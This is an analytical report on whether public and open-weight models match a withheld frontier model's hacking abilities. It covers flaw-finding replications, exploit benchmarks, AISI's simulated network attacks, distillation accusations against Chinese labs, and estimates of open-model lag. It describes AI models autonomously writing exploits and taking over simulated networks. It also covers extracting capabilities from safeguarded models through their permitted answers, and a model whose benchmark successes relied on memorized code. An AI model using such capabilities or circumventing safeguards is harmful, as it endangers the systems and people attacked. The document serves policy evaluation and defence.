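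The title of Vidoc's post therefore overstates the result, since neither model recovered more than three of the five cases. Vidoc also acknowledges that it had good evidence for only one of the two Botan flaws Anthropic had described. But three attempts are too few to show that a model can't find a flaw. A model that succeeded 60% of the time would still fail all three about 6% of the time, so GPT-5.4 may well be able to find the OpenBSD flaw. The difference between the two models on OpenBSD is as large as it can be with three attempts each, but Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, still gives a two-sided *p* of 0.10.

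AISLE and Vidoc both have a commercial interest in their conclusions. Fort writes that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model," and AISLE sells such a system. Vidoc argues that companies need outside tools to sort and check models' findings, and it sells those tools. Both would find it harder to sell their products if customers believed that only Mythos Preview could do the work. But AISLE published full transcripts, and both companies reported results that weakened their case.

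### How much the objections matter

Most of these models are unlikely to have remembered the flaws from training, even though the flaws were already public when the models were tested. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025 and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, before anyone had written a description of the flaws. Anthropic's researchers searched for them in the weeks before the April announcement. Vidoc doesn't say whether its agents could search the web, so they might have looked something up.

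The more serious problem is that the testers showed the models where to look, as a commenter pointed out in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. AISLE also gave hints, such as telling a model to consider how numbers wrap around when they get too large. For the OpenBSD flaw, that hint nearly gives away the answer. Fort accepts that his results are an upper limit on what the models would do in a fully autonomous search, but he replies that a good harness narrows the search to a small piece of code anyway, and that both AISLE's and Anthropic's systems do this.

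That is a reasonable reply, but AISLE's experiment didn't include narrowing down where to look. Vidoc's test comes closer because the model decided how to divide the FreeBSD file. It split the file into 42 pieces, and the flaw was in the thirtieth. Vidoc still chose the file, whereas Anthropic's system chose from hundreds.

Cost alone probably wouldn't stop someone from doing the full search with public models. At Vidoc's upper limit of $30 per file, searching a thousand files would cost $30,000, compared with under $20,000 for Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD. The number of false reports from those thousand files matters more, and Vidoc gives no figure for it.

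In AISLE's test, the six models raised false alarms in 12 of 18 runs on the corrected code. Even at a much lower rate, false alarms would far outnumber real flaws in a large project, where almost all the code is safe. Fort argues that the system around the model has to remove them. Anthropic's experience supports him on memory errors, which software can usually confirm by making the program crash. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 sent Firefox 112 reports of memory errors, all of them genuine. A weaker model with a good system around it can therefore be very reliable on these errors. Checking for a crash works less well for logic errors, such as accepting a forged certificate, because the program keeps running normally.

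The results of real searches are hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence, found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations rose after Mythos Preview arrived, to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But these organizations had a lot of free credits and a strong reason to search, and Opus 4.6 might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. The same uncertainty applies to the more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity that the partners had found by June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

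The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that is among the most heavily checked in the world, got much less out of the model. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had reportedly already used several other AI scanners, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too, and that its advantage may mostly be fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter.

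The last objection is that finding a flaw is only part of an attack. AISLE and Vidoc both say they didn't test whether their models could build a working exploit. Fort replies that defenders need exploits much less often than they need flaws found and repaired. He's right about defenders, which is a good reason for them to start using the cheap models. But Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of attackers, who do need exploits.

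### Building the exploit

Mythos Preview had a much clearer lead in developing exploits. An independent company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the FreeBSD flaw too, but only with human guidance. An attacker could therefore get that exploit from a public model, but probably only with an expert's help. By contrast, Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked Mythos Preview to find a flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

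Two new tests by university researchers compare the models more systematically. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and automatically scores how far it gets. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in 21 cases. No other model did so in the standard harness. One other model on the public scoreboard did so twice using its own private harness, which suggests that the standard harness held back at least some competitors.

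ExploitGym is broader, with 898 known flaws and a two-hour limit for each. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. The testers ran each model in the harness its developer recommends, which is fairer than using one harness for all of them. But they switched off some of the target software's usual defenses, so the scores don't directly measure how well the models would attack real systems.

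Anthropic ran its own models on both tests, and ExploitBench's creators checked its results and transcripts. The flaws were public, so the models may have memorized some answers from their training data. A smaller test of financial programs called smart contracts avoids this problem by using 12 exploits reported after all the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model that succeeded on all 12 within eight tries. But the test compared only Anthropic's models, so it doesn't show how a competitor's would have done.

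Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit development, into one index. Mythos Preview scored clearly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was itself above the earlier trend. The replications measured a different part of the work, so they don't contradict this result.

### A whole attack on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the models on a complete simulated attack. In the simulation, "The Last Ones," an attacker who already has a foothold in a corporate network must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

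AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model, which never finished in ten attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to do better with more.

The network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders or active defensive tools, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

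GPT-5.5, a public model, soon matched that first result. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model finished 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's initial test. GPT-5.5 also scored 71.4% on a set of short expert-level tasks, slightly above Mythos Preview's 68.6%. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 completed the network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's April result.

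But AISI had since received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10. It also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower," in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Epoch AI explains that people were comparing GPT-5.5 with two different models under the same name. Some of the early results came from an internal version close to GPT-5.5 in ability, while the Glasswing partners got a stronger one. Even if GPT-5.5 matches the early version, that doesn't show it could replace the model Anthropic was withholding.

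The network test alone doesn't show that it couldn't, either. The difference between six successes in ten and three in ten could be chance, since Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.37. If two models were equally good and finished nine of their 20 attempts between them, a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time. Even Mythos Preview's original 3 of 10 against Opus 4.6's zero gives a *p* of about 0.21.

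Including the second network slightly strengthens the evidence that Mythos Preview has a real advantage. Epoch AI says that all the other models scored 0 of 10 on that network, so the newer Mythos Preview finished 9 of 20 attempts across the two networks and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 20 (*p* of about 0.08). This calculation is rough because it treats two different networks as one. The large gaps on the exploit tests are much better evidence.

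AISI's short tasks couldn't distinguish Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5 because both scored near the maximum. On the six longest tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded every time under a fairly low token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Anyone who looked only at these tasks would have concluded that a public model could do what Mythos Preview could.

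Another end-to-end test suggests that the difference between companies' models was still large. On CyScenarioBench, made by the security company Irregular, Epoch AI lists scores of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Anthropic's later public model, Opus 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%. The developers reported these scores themselves, but Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that they are comparable.

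### Open-weight models since April

The open-weight models that AISLE tested were cheap, and most were fairly old. In June, the Chinese company Z.ai released a much stronger one, GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it on par with leading US models at investigating security incidents and discovering flaws. Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for work close to the frontier.

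Open-weight models did less well in AISI's broader tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, about level with closed models released four to seven months before them. Those closed models came out before Mythos Preview, when no model had finished AISI's simulated network attack. So in June an open-weight model could apparently match the leading models at finding flaws but still not do what Mythos Preview had done in April.

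A better harness might close part of this gap. AISLE claims that its harness, using widely available models, matched or beat Mythos Preview's findings in some open-source projects, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. That would be a much stronger result than AISLE's April test, because the harness would have had to find the relevant code itself. But the company is reporting its own results, and they concern finding flaws, which is not where Mythos Preview had its clearest lead.

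### Why the parts spread before the whole

A long attack can fail at any step, so a small difference in reliability per step becomes a large difference at the end. Suppose that every step has the same chance of success, *p*, and that one failure ends the attempt. A model then finishes all 32 steps with probability *p*³² and completes on average

*p* + *p*² + … + *p*³² steps.

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing all 32 |
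|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |

A model that succeeds at 98% of single steps completes the whole attack nearly three times as often as one that succeeds at 95%. Someone who tested only single steps would find the two almost equal, and might reasonably say that one can do what the other does. The average numbers of steps in the last two rows happen to be close to the 16 and 22 that AISI measured for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. This is only an illustration, because the real steps aren't equally hard and a model can often try again. But it shows how two models could perform about the same on AISLE's or Vidoc's tasks and very differently on AISI's.

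A user can ask cheap models thousands of times to find a flaw in a short piece of code, and only one answer needs to be good. Fort makes a strong case that a lot of adequate searching can make up for less intelligence in this task. Repeated attempts are a weaker substitute for intelligence when the task is to invent an unusual way to use the flaw, because none of them may contain the right idea.

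A skilled attacker can supply what a model lacks. He might use an open-weight model to search for flaws, throw out the false alarms himself and write the exploit with some help from a public model. This would take longer than using Mythos Preview, but he could still carry out the attack. A beginner who can't tell a real flaw from a false one gets very little from the same models. As long as widely available models can each do only part of this work, restricting a model that can do all of it mostly affects people with little expertise, and experts who want to attack far more targets than they could handle by hand.

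The rest of the capability seems likely to spread too, because developers don't have to aim for it. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic didn't specifically train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees the same pattern across the industry. A company that builds a better programming assistant is therefore likely to build a better hacking tool as well.

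### Biology

There is much less evidence on biology. In one of the few published comparisons, the 2025 gpt-oss study by Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, even with further training. It did at most slightly better than other open-weight models, although those hadn't received the same training. All of these models are now old, so the study can't show whether a current open-weight model matches a current restricted one.

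More recent results are too general to show much about whether a model can help with dangerous biology. CAISI, the US government's testing center, judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. That judgment draws on tests of software, science and general knowledge, and a model can do well on ordinary science questions without being much help in a laboratory.

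Biology is also harder to test than hacking. Testers can run an exploit to see whether it works, but they can't safely try out a dangerous biological answer. They have to rely on written questions, and a high score on those may not mean that a person could carry out the work. Cybersecurity results are a poor substitute for biology tests, because filtering the training data is a more promising restriction for biology than for hacking. An open-weight model could therefore be close to the frontier in hacking and far behind it in biology, or the other way round.

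## Can a restricted model's capability reach other models through its answers?

In Anthropic's June comparison, the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 wrote the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. Whether people could get that exploit elsewhere doesn't depend on how Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, made its model capable of writing it.

Where Kimi's ability came from matters a lot for what a restriction can achieve later. If Moonshot developed the ability independently, restricting Claude models can't remove it or delay the next improvement. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, cutting off access to those answers might slow the progress of its future models, but wouldn't affect the ones people have already downloaded. The US government says that Moonshot used Fable 5's answers to build a newer model, Kimi K3. This is plausible, but nobody has published evidence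 of how much K3 gained from them.

### What a model can learn from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model (the teacher), collects the answers, and trains another model (the student) on them. The training adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to produce the teacher's answers. The developer only needs to be able to prompt the teacher, not to have access to its weights.

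A student model can also learn from a teacher model without imitating it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes competitors who had Claude write practice tasks for their own models or grade the models' attempts. A student trained this way learns from its own attempts, so it may improve a great deal without sounding like Claude.

AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that secretly distill a competitor's model, against its terms of use.

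A model trained on another model's answers can learn only from what those answers contain. A worked solution to a programming problem shows most of the skill involved, while a final answer alone shows very little. This is probably why DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Anthropic, both tried to get Claude's reasoning as well as its answers.

How much a student model gains also depends on its existing ability. Good demonstrations quickly restored abilities that researchers had hidden in password-locked models, while training on a weaker model's answers made a capable model worse. So a student probably gains most from a clearly better teacher, on tasks it can already almost do.

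Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It cites no test of this, but the reasoning is sound, because a competitor distilling Claude collects the answers Claude gives and has no reason to train its own model on the refusals.

In an April White House memorandum, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that foreign companies could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models by copying them this way but could sell similar ones at lower prices, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

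### What would prove that one model learned from another?

Similar test scores are weak evidence that one model learned from another's answers. Companies with similar data and methods often reach similar results independently, and an easy test can give similar scores to models that differ in ability.

Style is only slightly better evidence of distillation. The internet is now full of text written by Claude and ChatGPT, and a new model can pick up their habits from ordinary web pages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of models distilled from Claude sometimes call themselves Claude, and that 45% of models whose only exposure to Claude's writing was through web pages do so too. Distilled models are then twice as likely as the others to call themselves Claude. Someone who had put the chance that a model was distilled at 25% should raise it to 40% after seeing the model call itself Claude,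 which still leaves distillation less likely than not.

Access logs are much more informative. They show which accounts sent which requests and when, and a provider can sometimes connect the accounts to a company. If those accounts sent thousands of variations of the same prompt, the company was probably collecting training data. But the logs can't show whether the company used the answers or how much its model improved. The provider holds the logs and is usually a competitor, so its claims are more credible if someone independent has seen them.

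A trace in the student's outputs can show that it was trained on the restricted model's answers. The best trace is something the student is unlikely to have learned elsewhere, such as a rare mistake or a harmless pattern that the provider put only into answers sent to suspicious accounts. If Kimi K3 has a habit that may have come from Fable 5, outsiders could check whether the Kimi models that Moonshot finished before Fable 5's release have it too. If they do, Fable 5 wasn't the original source.

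Measuring how much a model gained from the suspected answers requires training it twice, once with those answers and once with the same amount of good material from another source. If the first version solves 60% of a set of tasks and the second solves 50%, the answers added ten percentage points. If the second version were trained without the replacement material, some of the difference might come from the first version's additional training. Only the accused company has the data to run this comparison properly on its own model, and it has little reason to publish the result.

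### Anthropic's evidence

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The table shows what Anthropic reported about each company.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | What linked the accounts to the company |
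|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fit its public product plans |

These are specific claims about named companies, and Anthropic says other firms in some cases saw the same actors on their own platforms. It would be surprising if the whole account were wrong. Still, Anthropic described its evidence without publishing it. Its post contains no logs, and the one prompt it includes only approximates the real ones. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and it used the findings to argue for chip export controls it already supported.

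Even if every figure is right, the post shows only that the companies collected answers. Anthropic could observe MiniMax unusually closely, having caught it before MiniMax released the model it was training. But Anthropic didn't report how much better that model became.

### The White House's claim about Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised to release its weights on July 27. It was the largest open model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, an article in the Russian outlet The Insider. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks, but not Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

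Kratsios made his accusation in a July 22 post on X, quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*: "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable." He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He didn't publish the information or say where it came from. A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that the government would consider sanctions against companies that stole American intellectual property (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*).

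Many outsiders doubted the claim because of the timing. Fable 5 was withdrawn in June, so Moonshot could have used the public version for only about 18 days before it unveiled K3. No company could train a model of that size from scratch in that time. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV also claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May, but nobody has confirmed this.

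Given the timing, Fable 5 is very unlikely to have been the main source of K3's abilities, but Moonshot could still have used it to some extent. After the long first stage of training, developers usually refine a model using far less data and time. They can also start collecting a new model's answers quickly. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

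Soon after K3's launch, people shared a screenshot in which it introduced itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis in which K3 did this in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider. This makes it more likely that K3's training data contained a lot of text from Claude, but it doesn't show which Claude model the text came from. Moonshot could have collected the text from older models, as Anthropic had alleged in February, or picked it up from the web.

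Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers criticized the lack of evidence for the government's claim, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. They were right that Kratsios hadn't publicly proved the claim, but K3 could contain real innovations and also have learned from Claude.

### What China said

Moonshot had not publicly responded by July 23, according to Hamit. China's Ministry of Commerce responded on July 27 in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), saying the accusations had no evidence or legal basis. It argued that Chinese and American companies had released their models too close together for distillation to explain the Chinese ones, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

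The ministry named none of those American companies and offered no evidence against them. It never mentioned Moonshot or K3, so it did not directly deny that Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable 5's answers. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology noted that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was common in both countries. The ministry's point about timing counts somewhat against the claim about Fable 5, but much less against the claim that Moonshot had been collecting Claude's answers for months.

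### The agencies' advisory

The US government made its most detailed accusations of distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on September 8 by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development work.

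The agencies repeated Kratsios's claim in stronger terms, writing that Moonshot had taken "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. The advisory's section on Moonshot doesn't state how much data Moonshot took, when it collected the data or how the agencies know. Most of the section is a list of 18 American models that Moonshot allegedly used. One of them is gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so Moonshot didn't need secret access to learn from it.

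The section on DeepSeek has a more serious problem. The agencies write that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and they date R1's release to early 2025. But their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so it can't have helped to train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the section doesn't mention any. This error doesn't make the claim about K3 false, but it's a reason not to accept the lists on trust.

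The amounts also don't show how important distillation was. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so billions of tokens from American models would be a tiny share. They could still have a large effect if a company used them in the last stages of training, where it needs much less data and quality matters more. To call distillation the core of a company's work, the agencies would need evidence of what the models could do without it.

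The agencies probably know more than they published, because intelligence services rarely reveal their sources. Three of them were willing to name six companies. This makes it quite credible that Chinese companies collected a lot of answers from American models, but it adds much less support to the claim that a particular capability of K3 came from Fable 5.

China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory within a day. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, credited the country's progress in AI to its own technological strength, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reports that in April the ministry called earlier American claims "utterly groundless." The commerce ministry said distillation was a normal technical and commercial matter that Washington was politicizing,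 according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). These statements contain no evidence about how Moonshot trained K3.

### How much can a developer stop by blocking answers?

Fable 5 blocks requests that its classifiers identify as distillation. It also routes most dangerous requests to a weaker Opus model, so a company that tried to collect exploits from Fable 5 would have received mostly the weaker model's answers, unless it could also bypass the safeguards.

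This protection is incomplete because dangerous skills partly depend on harmless ones. Mythos Preview's exploits rely on the same general coding and reasoning skills that Moonshot allegedly wanted from Claude. A developer can't hide those skills without making its model useless to paying customers.

Two studies suggest that some dangerous capability does reach other models through a restricted model's answers. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training a weaker model on a safeguarded model's permitted answers closed about 40% of the gap between the two on a set of harmful tasks. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found that using a weaker model together with a safeguarded one produced a partial gain without any training.

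The gap remained in both studies, and the results depended heavily on the weaker model. On one hacking benchmark, Russinovich and colleagues found that one weaker model, with help, solved 3 of 9 tasks it had failed alone, while another solved none of 22. The 40% figure comes from two models released in 2024, so it may not hold for current ones. Safeguards on the stronger model seem to reduce what other models can get from it, but don't eliminate it.

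A company that can't distill one model can also turn to another. The 18 models on the agencies' list for Moonshot come from four American developers. If Anthropic had blocked every distillation request to Fable 5, Moonshot could have gone on collecting answers from GPT-5 or an older Claude model. It would have lost only the extra benefit of learning from Fable 5 rather than the next best model it could reach. Nobody has measured that difference, and it may be small for skills that several of the models share. This is a good reason for American companies to share information about suspicious accounts, as the agencies recommend, since a block works much better if every strong model has it.

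Some of the agencies' other advice could make models harder to compare. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies suggest providers watch for accounts that send requests around the clock, and quietly give suspected distillers altered answers or a less capable model. An independent tester who runs thousands of similar prompts day and night looks a lot like a distiller. If a provider confuses the two, the tester will record a falsely low score without knowing it, and may conclude that the model lacks a capability it has.

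## How long does a restriction last, and what does it gain?

Even if a developer blocked every attempt to copy its model using the model's answers, competitors could still catch up through their own work. Restricting one model therefore mostly delays access to a dangerous capability. For hacking, recent measurements suggest that open-weight models catch up in roughly four to seven months. The delay can be much shorter if another company sells a comparable closed model, one whose weights it keeps private.

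### Why capabilities spread

Training a model takes a lot of computing power, but researchers keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less computing power over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train better models over time. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had described the same two effects for training data.

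Pilz and colleagues consider when developers with different budgets would reach a hypothetical capability. The biggest spender reaches it first. A developer with a moderate budget reaches it later, once training has become efficient enough, but by then the biggest spender has a much better model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first model with some capability costs $1 billion to train, that a competitor can spend $100 million, and that the cost of matching the first model falls by two-thirds every year. The competitor then has to wait

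log(1,000/100) / log(3) ≈ 2.1 years

Real competitors have caught up much faster than this. Some have larger budgets, and competitors can also learn from published research, train on a stronger model's answers, or concentrate on a single skill. Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3, its August 2026 model, to find software vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

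Meanwhile, the leading models keep improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 159 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). So a restriction on a particular model loses its value as others catch up, but defenders with access to the newest restricted models can still stay ahead of attackers who lack that access.

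### What happened with GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. Six months later, two graduate students at Brown University published a copy of about the same size, trained with roughly $50,000 worth of computing power. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

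In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert mentions GPT-2 as one of several scares that came and went. He thinks people who want to spread false information face obstacles other than a lack of text.

The GPT-2 case shows that a restriction may last only until a competent outsider spends the money to replicate the model. But it is only weak evidence that restrictions are pointless, because GPT-2's abilities turned out to be of little use to wrongdoers. Lambert considers Mythos a harder case, since the danger to vulnerable software is much more tangible than the earlier fears.

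### How far behind are open-weight models?

Testers measure how far an open-weight model lags by giving it the same tasks as a series of older closed models. They find the closed model with the most similar score and count the months between the two release dates.

AISI tested models in July 2026 on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, ranging from work for a technically minded beginner to work for an expert. Each model got five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

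On the simulated 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to stick to a long plan. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the leaders in hacking even at release. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months therefore understates how far DeepSeek lags on long attacks.

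The gap was six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of models from 2025, so it seems to have narrowed. AISI trusts the network results less than the short-task results because it has only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It warns that the tests cover only hacking and support no conclusions about other capabilities.

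Other organizations have reported similar figures. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. Epoch AI's figure for hacking alone is six to seven months (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in hacking and to the older GPT-5.2 in overall ability. CAISI's parent agency estimated that GLM-5.3 lagged by about four months, according to the Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

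| Tester | Open-weight model | What the test covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI (Edwards and Emberson) | Best at each time, January to May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
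| Epoch AI (Lee and Barry) | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| CAISI's parent agency (The Straits Times) | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |

CAISI's figures suggest that open-weight models are closer to the leaders in hacking than in overall ability, but Epoch AI's suggest the opposite. Estimates of the gap for the same model, GLM-5.3, range from four months to seven, so a difference of a month or two is too small to rely on.

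The scores behind the estimates are also imprecise. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5, released eight months earlier, scored 150.0, well within that range. GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 159.4, just above the range. Kimi K2.6's score alone is therefore compatible with a lag of eight months or almost none. This comparison somewhat overstates the uncertainty in the estimates, because the errors in different models' scores are probably related, and an average over several models is more reliable than one comparison.

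Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* finds that, compared with private tests, public ones underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Developers may be tuning their models to well-known tests, or the models may have seen the answers. However, people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open-weight models, and poor hosting can make the gap look larger than it is.

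GLM-5.3 illustrates both problems with public tests. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Fable 5, so by that test it would have no lag. But Z.ai had trained it for this kind of work. Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code for GLM-5.3 to find, and saw signs of memorization. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code memorized from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some of those runs, the memorized code only supported something the model had already found, so memorization doesn't fully explain all of those successes.

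### What a few months mean

One way to make a lag in months more concrete is to convert it into the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months for hacking. Progress has since sped up, so suppose it doubles every 4.7 months. Open-weight models that trail by four to seven months can then do tasks that are shorter by a factor of

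2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8 to 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8

If the best closed models could complete tasks that take an expert ten hours, open-weight models could complete tasks that take an expert about 3.6 to 5.5 hours. An attacker using open-weight models would be at a real disadvantage but could still do a lot of damage, especially if they could divide a long attack into shorter pieces themselves.

This calculation assumes both groups of models have improved at the same steady rate, but they haven't. AISI says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Right after such a jump, the difference in task length can be much larger than 2.8. AISI also warns that its lag estimate doesn't predict how quickly open-weight models will make the same jump.

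### How long did the restriction on Mythos Preview last?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Anyone could then download it, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview perform similarly on at least one important test, the Chrome exploit test ExploitBench, on which Anthropic ran GLM-5.3. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. That is about 8.2 attempts per exploit for GLM-5.3 and 7.3 for Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates would run from about −3 to 6 percentage points, but the test has only 41 flaws, so the true interval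 is wider. Still, an attacker who could choose between the two models would hardly care about a difference this small.

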